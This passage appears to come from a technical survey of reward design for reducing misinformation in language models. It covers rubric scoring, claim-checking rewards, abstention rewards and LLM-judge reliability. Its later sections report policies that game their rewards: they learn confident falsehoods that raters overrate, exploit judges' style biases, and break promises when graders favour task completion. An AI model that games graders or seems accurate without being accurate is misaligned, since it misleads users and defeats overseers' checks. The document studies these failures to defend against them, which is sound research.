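The list also reflects small improvements. If the policy changes "will" to "may", the level falls to 7. Dropping the sentence about the CDC lowers it to 5, and mentioning side effects and resistance lowers it to 4. A single score might stay at 6 for all of these versions, which would give GRPO no difference in reward to learn from.

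However, the final version still says that antibiotics may shorten a cold. An answer that correctly advises against antibiotics but fails the other four criteria would have a level of 6, so the policy would get a higher reward for the polished but false answer. Preventing this requires the first criterion to weigh more than the other four combined, which means at least 7 points here. Alternatively, the rater can use the list to give one overall score that gives the central claim the most weight. This may partly explain why that method worked better for Gunjal and colleagues.

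The first and third criteria mention antibiotics because generic criteria helped so little in Gunjal's experiment. Someone has to write these details for each question, but the same rubric then works for every answer the policy writes. The second criterion has to stay open-ended to catch errors nobody anticipated, so it still depends on what the rater knows or can look up.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source grading tool that handles such lists. If a rubric contains only penalties, the score starts at 1 and falls in proportion to the weight of those that apply, which gives 1 − 8/10 = 0.2 for the example. An empty answer could then get a perfect score. A developer can prevent this by adding a criterion worth 5 points for answering the question. The tool then subtracts the penalties from the points earned, divides by the maximum of 5, and raises any negative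 result to 0. For the example, (5 − 8)/5 is negative, so the score is 0. But the versions with levels of 7 and 5 also get 0, so the policy no longer learns which is better. Leaving negative scores as they are would be better for GRPO.

*Autorubric* also lets the rater answer "cannot assess", for instance when it can't open a cited source. By default, the tool then skips that criterion. With the original penalty-only list, the example would lose 6 of the remaining 8 points and score 0.25, slightly more than the 0.2 it gets when the rater knows that the answer misused the source. A policy could learn from this to cite sources that the rater can't open.

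### Ratings or true/false verdicts for each criterion

Each criterion in the example either applies or doesn't, but an answer can leave out only some of the context, for example by mentioning side effects but not resistance. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, treats each yes-or-no verdict as the result of a rater comparing a hidden score with a cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.5, an answer that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 gets the same verdict. Cole therefore recommends at least three grades, such as 0, 0.5 and 1. This recommendation rests on a statistical argument rather than a training experiment, and the underlying model approximately fit data from mathematics and science but failed on HealthBench.

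In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this question in training. Their raters judged each criterion separately, with either a true/false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10, and a program added up the weighted results. They trained two small policies on Gunjal's medical and science questions, used two raters, and had a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, grade the policies' answers on four test sets.

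Ratings led to the better policy in 10 of the 16 comparisons. This is weak evidence by itself, because coin flips would produce 10 or more about 23% of the time. But the result depended on the rater. Ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B, the stronger of the two raters, by an average of 1.1 points out of 100, but in only three of eight with Qwen2.5-3B. In a later check with a larger, 7B policy, ratings did better in three of four comparisons.

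Fewer ties probably explain much of the advantage. With true/false verdicts, 26–38% of answer pairs within a group received the same reward. Ratings reduced this share for every combination of policy, rater and subject.

Ratings were not consistently more accurate than true/false verdicts. GPT-OSS-20B's ratings trained better policies than its verdicts did, but they agreed less with three stronger models. The two agreement figures aren't quite comparable, because a rating of 9 counts as 90% correct when the stronger models give a 10, while a matching "true" counts as 100% correct. Some of the apparent loss of accuracy may come from how agreement was scored.

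The same caution applies to *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which argues against partial credit. It reports a macro F1 of 0.72–0.76 between LLM and human graders with two grades, but only 0.53–0.57 with three. A third grade creates more opportunities to disagree, and macro F1 gives no credit for near misses, which are common on graded scales. When Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 chatbot conversations, it chose the exact level in only 38–58% of judgments on four graded criteria, such as helpfulness, but was within one level in 85–93%. Its yes/no verdicts on factual accuracy were right 87% of the time. Since factual accuracy was the only yes/no criterion, it is unclear whether the format or the subject explains the higher accuracy.

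Mixing yes/no questions and scales makes sense for a misinformation rubric. Whether an answer recommends antibiotics is close to a yes/no question, while missing context and unsupported certainty suit a scale.

### The verdict before the critique

Zhang and colleagues also varied whether the rater wrote a critique (a short explanation) before or after its true/false verdict. Giving the verdict before the critique led to the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons. The advantage was clearest with the weaker rater, and the researchers suggest that a mistaken critique can lead such a rater to the wrong verdict. In Pelrine's study, by contrast, GPT-4 was more accurate when it wrote an analysis first. But GPT-4 was a much stronger rater, and it had to recall facts about a political claim rather than check an answer against one criterion.

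Oddly, verdict-first also beat asking for a verdict alone, with 12 wins, three losses and a tie. An LLM writes one token after another, so a critique that follows the verdict can't affect it. The difference must come from chance or from the wording of the prompt, perhaps because a model judges differently when asked to explain its verdict. Either way, a developer can use the verdict-first prompt and stop the rater after the verdict, which gives the same reward with less compute.

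### One judgment or many

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, compared five ways of prompting an LLM to grade with a rubric:

- **Single rubric**: The LLM reads the complete scoring guide and gives one score.
- **Rewritten rubric**: An LLM first restructures the guide and adds more detailed rules.
- **List of items**: The LLM judges each item in a separate call, and a program adds up the yes/no verdicts.
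- **Decomposed criteria**: An LLM splits the guide into smaller criteria, and an algorithm tunes their weights on synthetic answers.
- **Optimized prompt**: A software tool called DSPy tunes the prompt on synthetic answers.

They tested these methods on four sets of texts that experts had graded: school essays, chatbot responses to harmful requests, long answers about biology, and logs of AI agents trying to order DNA. The error is the average distance from the experts' score as a share of the scale, so 0.1 would mean one point on a scale from 0 to 10. These are the errors for GPT-4.1:

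| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Rewritten rubric | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| List of items | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Decomposed criteria | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
| Optimized prompt | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

The single rubric was best or practically tied for best on all four. Dev and colleagues suspect that tuning on synthetic answers fitted the prompts to examples that didn't resemble the real ones. On harmful requests, the decomposed criteria had more than twice the error of the single rubric. Three experts had each judged whether the chatbot complied, so a response's total could only be 0, 1, 2 or 3. A weighted sum of small criteria can fall between these values, which may explain some of the error.

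These results don't contradict *Rubrics as Rewards*, because RAND's single rubric is much closer to Gunjal's score with the checklist in view than to the bare score. RAND didn't test a score without a scoring guide. In both studies, one judgment with the criteria in view generally worked better than a sum of separate verdicts. However, RAND measured only accuracy, and its error figure penalizes uniform leniency, which doesn't affect GRPO. It also used older models, none of them reasoning models.

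Smaller raters may benefit from judging one item at a time. On the biology answers, which had up to 22 items each, the list of items reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.175 to 0.148. With just 48 answers, only Claude 3.5 Haiku's improvement is larger than the statistical uncertainty. On the DNA orders, the list of items increased the error for all five models.

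Separate calls also multiply the computation required. Gunjal's rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, so a run on the scale of *DeepSeekMath* would take about 69 million calls instead of nine million. A compromise is to ask for all the verdicts in a single call, but when Zhang and colleagues tried this, the resulting policy was worse in 10 of 16 comparisons. GPT-OSS-20B still judged fairly well, but Qwen2.5-3B became more lenient, especially on criteria near the start and middle of the list. In one of that model's science runs, the share of tied answer pairs rose from 26% to 64%.

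## Counting true and false claims instead of rating the whole answer

Unlike a rubric, claim counting takes its checklist from the answer itself. A program splits the answer into factual claims, looks for evidence on each, and counts how many the evidence supports. For example, an answer might say that a virus causes colds, that antibiotics kill viruses, that a short course will clear up a cold sooner, and that rest and fluids ease the symptoms. Two of these four claims are true, so the answer's factual precision is 50%.

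Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2026) built a reward this way in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They rejected a bare LLM rating, arguing that even the best LLMs hallucinate (make up facts) and so can't reliably judge the facts in a long answer. They didn't test this by training a model on such ratings. Their own checker is also an LLM, but it judges one short claim at a time and can consult search results. Some of its advantage may come from access to evidence, which also helps LLMs that rate whole texts.

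The checking follows VeriScore, a method from 2024. An LLM extracts the verifiable claims from each sentence, a program searches Google for each claim, and an LLM decides whether the results support it. If the results don't support a true claim, it counts against the answer just as a false claim does. Opinions and remarks too vague to check aren't counted.

### A reward with three terms

If an answer contains T claims and the search results support F of them, its reward is

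$$R(x,y)=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\,\log(1+F)+\mu\cdot\mathbb{1}[\,y\succ y_{\text{ref}}\,]$$

The first term is close to the factual precision, and the second rewards detail. The third adds μ if an LLM judges the answer better than a reference answer to the same question, and nothing otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

Chen and colleagues tried λ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1. With natural logarithms, the first two terms come to:

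| | 9 of 10 claims true | 45 of 50 claims true |
|---|---|---|
| Precision term | 0.818 | 0.882 |
| Detail term, λ = 0.01 | 0.023 | 0.038 |
| Sum | 0.841 | 0.921 |
| Detail term, λ = 0.1 | 0.230 | 0.383 |
| Sum | 1.048 | 1.265 |

Both answers are 90% accurate, but the longer one scores higher even without the detail term because the team added 1 to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. If an answer has no false claims, its precision term is 0.5 with one true claim and 0.98 with fifty.

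The formula also determines how likely a new claim must be to count as true before adding it raises the expected reward. For the answer with 9 of 10 true claims, that probability must exceed 82% with the precision term alone, 81% with the detail term at λ = 0.01, and 73% with the detail term at λ = 0.1.

### Shrinking answers and irrelevant facts

The detail term is there because an LLM can state one fact correctly much more easily than fifty. Chen and colleagues report that rewarding factuality alone can make answers much shorter. The comparison term addresses answers that are accurate but mostly irrelevant. In an early experiment, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that Wildes was an immigration attorney and that details about his work weren't readily available, then listing many correct facts about immigration law. Such an answer scores well on both precision and detail,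 and in the extreme case a model could do the same by reciting one accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question.

The team tested the terms in different combinations. These are averages over six sets of test questions:

| Reward | Precision | True claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
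| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and comparison | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone didn't reduce detail here. The number of true claims had fallen earlier, to 17.5, when the team trained the model to imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers. Ordinary precision gives a perfect score to an answer whose only claim is true, but the reward adds 1 to the denominator, so the same answer scores only half. That could explain why answers shrank in the earlier training but not here.

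Without the comparison term, adding the detail term raised precision and the number of true claims, but GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers only 36.9% of the time. The extra facts were general and less relevant to the question. Adding the comparison term raised the win rate above 50%, except when λ was 0.1. For this term, the original model wrote its own answer to each question and compared it with the policy's. The reward therefore still includes an LLM's opinion of the whole answer, but as a pairwise judgment of quality.

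### The main result and the cost

The main model used μ = 0.1 and λ = 0, so its reward had no detail term. The team trained it from Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 questions, using a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The hallucination rate (the share of claims without support) fell from 55.0% to 31.9%. The number of true claims rose by 23%, and the win rate of 54.4% indicates that the answers stayed helpful.

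This is a large improvement, although almost a third of the claims still lacked support. In one example, the original model's description of Bellevue Hospital in New York listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist who had worked there. The trained model left out that claim and many other invented names and dates.

Training and testing used different LLMs to check claims, but both followed the VeriScore procedure. No people checked the results. Human checking would have cost an estimated $4 per answer. The researchers acknowledge that the policy may have learned VeriScore's quirks.

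The original VeriScore takes about two minutes to check an answer. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by processing all the sentences, searches and claims in parallel. With four answers to each of 4,000 questions, checking one answer at a time would take 22 days at the old speed and 22 hours at the new one. This mostly saves waiting time, since the searches and LLM calls are still needed. The checker alone ran on 32 high-end GPUs.

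### One contradiction and the reward is zero

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* describes a binary reward for the whole answer instead of a count of claims. For each answer, a program retrieves eight passages from web pages that the team had saved for that question. An LLM then checks the whole answer against the passages in a single call. The reward is 0 if the LLM finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. Checking an answer this way is two to four times faster than using VeriScore.

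The team trained Qwen3-8B with this reward and two others:

| Reward | Hallucination rate in long answers | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| LLM rating of overall quality, 0–10 | 65.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| Binary | 37.5% | 53.9 |

In biographies, the binary reward cut wrong claims per answer from 21.2 to 5.0, while correct claims fell only slightly, from 8.8 to 8.6.

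The rating in the table measured overall quality, so its failure is weak evidence about misinformation ratings. Another experiment is more relevant because the same LLM, with access to retrieved evidence, rated factuality from 0 to 10. The policy exploited the LLM's bias toward certain writing styles. This is direct evidence that a graded factuality score can be a worse reward than a yes/no verdict from the same judge.

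The comparison with VeriScore is less conclusive because the VeriScore reward apparently lacked a comparison term. The drop in AlpacaEval score under that reward resembles the low win rate in Chen's precision-only run, and adding the term might have prevented much of the drop.

Like any true/false label, the binary reward is the same for one error as for twenty, which matters most for long answers. Suppose each claim independently has a 90% chance of being true. An answer with ten claims is free of errors 35% of the time, but one with fifty claims only 0.5% of the time. In a GRPO group of eight fifty-claim answers, all eight would contain an error 96% of the time. If the checker found the errors, every reward would be 0 and the policy would learn nothing from that group. In practice, the checker gets only eight passages and misses some errors, so more answers pass.

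The easiest way to avoid contradictions is to say less. When the researchers weakened the penalty for drifting from the original model, the policy wrote very short, uninformative answers.

### Scoring each sentence against evidence

FSPO, which CorVer outperformed, falls between a count and a single verdict. Li and Ng (2025) introduced it in *The Hallucination Dilemma*. It scores each sentence of the model's reasoning +1 if the supplied evidence implies it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. The checker judges each sentence directly, so the score avoids the noise of two prefix ratings. The total reward is the average sentence score, plus 1 if the final answer is correct.

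FSPO then adjusts the advantage of individual sentences. A contradicted sentence in an answer that is better than the group's average gets a negative advantage, and a supported sentence in a below-average answer gets a positive one. This keeps true sentences from losing probability because of a false one nearby.

But the size of the adjustment still comes from the whole answer. A supported sentence gets +2 in an answer with an advantage of −2, but only +0.5 in an answer with an advantage of +0.5. FSPO therefore reinforces the same sentence four times as strongly when it appears in the worse answer.

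Li and Ng used FSPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 questions paired with Wikipedia passages and 8,000 mathematics problems. The share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%. On HaluEval, where the model picks the correct answer to a question, accuracy rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. The reward for correct final answers probably accounts for part of these gains. However, FSPO also did better on HaluEval than training with the same rewards but no sentence-level adjustment, so the adjustment seems to help. The method needs reliable evidence for every training question, which a developer may not have for ordinary chatbot conversations.

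### Doing the searches before training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, avoid searching during training. Beforehand, the original model answers each question eight times, and LLMs extract the claims and check them against Wikipedia. This produces two things:

- **A checklist** of about ten true facts per question, without duplicates and unimportant details.
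- **A truthfulness reward model**, trained on the supported and refuted claims, which scores a new claim without seeing any evidence.

During training, half of the reward is the average truthfulness score of the answer's claims. A quarter is the share of checklist facts that the answer states correctly, and another quarter is the answer's accuracy on the checklist facts it mentions. Smaller terms cover style, format and length.

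The preparation took about 20 hours. Afterwards, scoring an answer took 2.0 seconds on average, compared with 10.9 seconds for a parallel version of VeriScore. VeriScore also needed about 33 searches and 334,000 tokens of LLM input per answer, while the new method needed no searches and 1,500 tokens. For a run with nine million answers, as in *DeepSeekMath*, VeriScore would need roughly 300 million searches.

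The truthfulness model correctly judged about 83% of claims on a test with equal numbers of true and false ones. False claims are much rarer in practice. About 95% of the 14-billion-parameter model's claims that Wikipedia could settle were true. If the truthfulness model misjudges 17% of both true and false claims, then out of 1,000 such claims it would reject about 160 true ones and 40 false ones, so about four out of five rejected claims would be true.

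The model also wasn't trained on the claims that couldn't be confirmed or refuted from Wikipedia, about a sixth of the total, so its scores for such claims may mean little. Because it starts from the same base model as the policy, it may also share the policy's factual errors. Li and colleagues acknowledge this risk and rely on the Wikipedia labels to reduce it.

They also tested the two halves of the reward separately. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B on questions based on Wikipedia articles. Recall is the number of true claims divided by a target of 32, capped at 100%.

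| Reward | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.5% | 66.1% |
| Checklist only | 42.4% | 67.8% |
| Truthfulness model only | 72.4% | 36.9% |
| Both | 55.2% | 68.1% |

With the truthfulness model alone, the answers lost much of their detail, as Chen's team had warned. The truthfulness score is a plain average without the extra 1 in the divisor, so a single safe claim can earn nearly the full reward. The checklist counteracts this by rewarding specific facts that are relevant to the question.

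### What "I don't know" should earn

An answer that says only "I don't know" makes no claims. The first two terms of Chen's reward are both 0 for this answer, the same as for an answer in which every claim is false. The binary reward gives it a 1, the same as a perfect answer. *TruthRL* gives it a 0, halfway between a correct answer (+1) and a wrong one (−1). *TruthRL* also tests other rewards for abstaining, using Llama 3.1 8B and short factual questions with retrieved web pages.

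| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −1 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 20.1 points and correct answers by 3.7 points. Raising it further to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by only 3.6 more points and correct answers by another 6.1. Zero is therefore a sensible default, though a developer who considers a wrong answer far worse than no answer, for instance about drug doses, might still choose 0.5.

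The result also depends on the checker. When the researchers replaced their LLM checker with a simple rule, the model abstained on nearly every question. It got 3.6% wrong and practically none right. The rule presumably rejected correct answers with unexpected wording, so the model was rarely rewarded for answering. A claim checker that often fails to find evidence for true claims could likewise teach a policy to leave those claims out.

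*TruthRL* treats each answer as a single claim with a known verdict. A long answer can state one claim confidently and another with doubt, so a developer would need to reward honest uncertainty claim by claim.

### A less favorable comparison

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained several models with the VeriScore and binary rewards. They scored the models by combining precision with the number of true claims, averaged over five sets of questions.

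| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Both rewards clearly helped Llama but did almost nothing for the two smaller Qwen3 models. The binary reward had greatly reduced hallucinations in Qwen3-8B when its creators tested it. The measure may explain part of the difference, because a model that makes fewer claims can gain precision but lose credit for detail. Luo and colleagues also tested the rewards as rivals to their own method, so they had less reason to tune the rewards. Still, a developer shouldn't assume the large gains will carry over to another model.

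Their own method trains the model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then write the answer from the reliable steps. To make the training examples, they checked each step with VeriScore and used GPT-5 to remove unreliable content from the answers. This first stage of training raised Qwen3-8B to 69.1 and Llama to 71.8. These results suggest that claim checks may be at least as useful for preparing training examples as for computing rewards, although the use of GPT-5 makes the comparison uneven.

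### True claims that mislead

These methods check whether claims are true, but misinformation can consist entirely of true claims. Here is an invented answer to the question whether antibiotics help against a cold:

> Antibiotics have saved millions of lives since the 1940s. Doctors often prescribe them to people with coughs and sore throats. Their side effects are usually mild. Most people who take them for a cold feel better within ten days. Some people who don't take them develop a sinus infection.

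Every sentence is true, but a reader would conclude that antibiotics help and that going without them is risky. A careful rater might give it an 8 out of 10 for misinformation. Compare it with the honest answer "Antibiotics don't help against a cold, because a virus causes it", which makes two true claims:

| Reward | Misleading answer | Honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chen's first two terms, λ = 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
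| Binary | 1 | 1 |
| Average sentence score | 1 | 1 |
| Ideal truthfulness model | 1 | 1 |

Chen's reward favors the misleading answer because that answer makes more claims. Even if the judge rates only the honest answer above the reference, the extra 0.1 raises the honest answer's reward to just 0.78.

Of the three methods that check only for false statements, the binary checker is the most likely to catch the problem, because it evaluates the question and the whole answer together. But it checks for contradictions, and the answer never states that antibiotics work, so it may still miss the problem. FSPO's checker and the truthfulness model judge sentences or claims one at a time, so they can't detect what the selection of statements implies.

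The checklist can detect an omission. If one of its ten facts is that antibiotics don't work against viruses, leaving it out reduces the share of facts covered by 0.1. That share makes up a quarter of the reward, so the penalty is only 0.025. *TruthRL* would do better on this question because its checker compares the answer with a known correct one, in this case "no". Many questions don't have such a short answer, though.

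The trained model's description of Bellevue Hospital is a milder real example. It lists insulin coma therapy for schizophrenia among the hospital's "significant contributions" to psychiatric care. Chen and colleagues note that the original model had left the therapy out. The trained model's description doesn't mention that doctors later abandoned the treatment as dangerous and ineffective, and checking whether Bellevue used it wouldn't reveal that omission.

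Claims also differ in importance. Two answers about a painkiller might each make nine true claims and one false claim, where one gives a maximum dose that could kill someone and the other gets the year of the drug's invention wrong. Both have a precision term of 0.82. Li's checklist leaves out unimportant facts but weights the rest equally. The score also depends on how the program splits sentences, since "the hospital opened in Manhattan in 1736 as an almshouse" could count as one claim or three.

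A developer could have the LLM extract what an answer implies as well as what it states. From the misleading answer, the LLM would then extract the false claim that antibiotics help against colds. Counting this claim like any other would lower the first two terms only to 0.73, still above the honest answer's 0.68, so a false main message would need a much larger penalty.

Another option is to give an LLM rater the evidence and verdict for each claim, then ask it to rate the misinformation level of the whole answer. The verdicts would provide facts the rater may not know, and the rater could account for the selection and importance of claims. But the reward would still be a graded LLM score, like the 0–10 factuality rating that the policy learned to exploit through style.

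## What a model learns when an LLM's scores are its reward

A policy can raise its score from an LLM rater by writing better answers or by writing answers that the rater overrates. To distinguish the two, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, treated the scores of a strong LLM, gpt-oss-120b, as correct and trained smaller raters to reproduce them. They then trained policies on the smaller raters' scores and had gpt-oss-120b grade the policies' answers. The scores measured overall quality, including accuracy, so the experiment provides indirect evidence about misinformation ratings.

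### Similar agreement, different results

gpt-oss-120b scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. The team used these scores to train two kinds of rater from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Direct raters give a score immediately. Reasoning raters write out their thinking first, and they learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its scores.

On 738 other answers from the same source, the direct and reasoning raters agreed with gpt-oss-120b about equally well. At 8 billion parameters, alpha was about 0.88 for the direct rater and 0.89 for the reasoning rater. A developer looking only at these figures would probably have picked the direct rater, which is much cheaper to run.

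The team then trained three small policies with GRPO, using the direct raters' and reasoning raters' expected scores as rewards. With either kind of rater, the reward kept rising until it was near the maximum of 9 for most policies. But gpt-oss-120b's score for the policies eventually fell with direct raters of every size, though later with larger ones. With the 4B and 8B reasoning raters, gpt-oss-120b's score rose along with the reward, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 updates and then quickly.

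The high-scoring policies had learned to mislead LLM raters, including GPT-4.1, which the team had not used in training. Both kinds of rater therefore led to reward hacking, where the reward rises but what it should measure doesn't improve. gpt-oss-120b didn't detect the reward hacking in the second case.

Further runs make it clearer how little the agreement figures predicted:

| Rater | Alpha with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's score for the policies |
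|---|---|---|
| 14B direct | 0.878 | Fell in the end |
| 14B direct, with a rubric for each prompt | 0.897 | Fell in the end |
| 4B reasoning, trained on scores only | 0.851 | Fell in the end |
| 4B reasoning, also trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 0.859 | Kept rising |
| 8B reasoning, also trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 0.893 | Kept rising |

The rater with the highest alpha was among those whose policies got worse, and the two 4B reasoning raters had nearly the same alpha but opposite results. One possible explanation is that raters trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning also learned its errors, so gpt-oss-120b misjudged the same text they did. The other raters would have made different errors, which gpt-oss-120b could detect. The experiment doesn't test this directly.

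### How training finds rare errors

The 738 test answers came from a variety of LLMs, none of which had been optimized for these raters' scores. Training a policy on those scores reinforces whatever text scores well, including text that the rater scores wrongly. An error that is rare in an ordinary sample can therefore largely determine what the policy learns.

Suppose two raters score 1,000 answers whose correct scores have a standard deviation of 2.5. The first scores every answer one point too high or too low, at random. The second scores 980 answers correctly but gives the other 20, which are falsehoods stated confidently, a 9 instead of a 2 because of their tone. Measured against the correct scores, both raters have an alpha between 0.92 and 0.93. But a policy trained on the second rater's scores can learn to raise its reward by stating falsehoods confidently, while the first rater's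 random errors don't favor any style of writing.

The effect depends on how hard the developer optimizes. If training includes a penalty with weight β for drifting from the original policy π₀, the policy with the best balance of reward and penalty is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

A smaller β allows stronger optimization. Suppose 58% of the original policy's answers deserve a 5, 40% deserve a 7, and 2% are confident falsehoods. Trained on the second rater's scores, the policy changes like this:

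| Penalty weight β | Confident falsehoods | Average reward | Average correct score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 8% | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 24% | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 8.4 | 3.4 |

Mild optimization helps because good answers replace mediocre ones, but stronger optimization replaces the good answers with confident falsehoods. This is called overoptimization. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimizing against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the score from a better reward model.

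The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it doesn't correct the rater. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty weights with their 14B direct rater, and gpt-oss-120b's score for the policy eventually fell at every weight.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems with known answers, using the weaker Flash-Lite as the judge. They observed overoptimization, with accuracy peaking at 72.6% and then falling while the reward kept rising. The reward was an average of eight votes, which reduces random error but not the repeated errors that a policy exploits. Switching to pairwise comparisons made the reward hacking start sooner.

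Agreement on a fixed test set still has some value. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies on school mathematics problems with eight different judges. The judges scored a correct answer above a wrong one between 68% and 89% of the time, and the more accurate judges generally ended up accepting fewer wrong answers. Liu's raters differed much less, which may be why small differences in alpha predicted so little.

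Before training, three of Wang's judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ordered answers correctly 83%, 84% and 89% of the time. By the end of training, they accepted 89%, 76% and 47%, respectively, of the same policy's wrong answers. A developer can use a test set to reject poor raters, but not to predict how often a good one will accept wrong answers later in training.

One reason is that a rater can reach the right verdict on the wrong grounds. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges' reasons with those of human experts. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the better answer about equally often, but o3-mini found only about half as many of the experts' reasons. In one example, where the task was to write advertisements of at most 100 characters, both models preferred the right answer. o3's explanation correctly identified that the other answer broke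 the limit, while o3-mini's gave the winner credit for a heading that mentioned the limit. A policy could earn that credit by including such a heading, even if its advertisements were too long.

### Learning to seem accurate

The equivalent danger with misinformation ratings is that the policy learns to seem accurate. If its answer about antibiotics and colds gets a poor score, the policy can raise the score by correcting the false claim or by making it more convincing. Training reinforces both changes if the rater scores a convincing false claim as highly as a corrected one.

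Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4B model on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning at length. In one convincing error from Wang's experiments, a policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted the answer.

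Zhou also shows when this problem can become large. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, f the share of wrong answers that the rater accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. The gap between the acceptance rate and the true accuracy is

$$\text{gap}=(1-a)\,f-a\,m\;\le\;1-a$$

The rater can overstate accuracy by up to 80 percentage points when 20% of answers are correct, but by at most 11 when 89% are. On TruthfulQA, where the model was already truthful 89% of the time, training produced no such overstatement.

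That is mildly reassuring for well-known myths, which current models usually get right. Recent events and obscure subjects offer many more opportunities for reward hacking, and raters also have less knowledge of them. Giving the rater evidence doesn't rule out hacking. The policy in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* exploited the style preferences of a rater that had retrieved passages. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive errors to be harder to detect in subjects other than mathematics, because a judge often has no calculation to check.

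Training may also make a model more sensitive to what its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested versions of o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught one copy of each version that graders reward finishing a task over honesty, and another copy the reverse. In a test where finishing the task meant breaking a promise, a late version broke it 87% of the time when taught that graders favor finishing the task, and 9% when taught that they favor honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The run didn't use misinformation ratings, but a model with this tendency might avoid only the falsehoods it expects a rater to penalize.

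### Combining several raters

One safeguard is to accept an answer only if several raters do. Zhou tested this with one model each from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. After the policy trained on the Qwen model's verdicts alone, the three raters unanimously accepted 65% of its wrong answers on average, up from 44% before training.

Using the joint verdict as the reward didn't help. The share of wrong answers that all three raters accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and a larger Qwen model not used in training also accepted wrong answers more often. The policy had apparently found errors that all the raters shared.

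*Judging the Judges* reports a small gain from training that ignored answers on which two raters disagreed. This suggests that combining raters can still remove errors that only one of them makes.

### Using a different kind of evaluator

A developer can also keep a separate evaluator out of training and use it only to check the policy. A model from another company may not be different enough from the training judge. Liu's policies misled GPT-4.1, even though it also used a different prompt and compared answers in pairs. In Wang's experiments, errors that fooled Qwen judges carried over only partly to a Llama model, so a second model will catch some hacking.

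Changing how the rater works made a bigger difference. In Zhou's tests, a rater told to recompute the answer still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted 1.2%. Zhou argues that reading a proposed answer pulls the rater towards it. If the rater answers independently and accepts only an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake.

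As a reward, this method prevented hacking but didn't teach the policy much. When the rater solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers during training, and the policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat. The method also needs a capable rater. On programming tasks, committing to an answer first made a 1.7B judge slightly worse.

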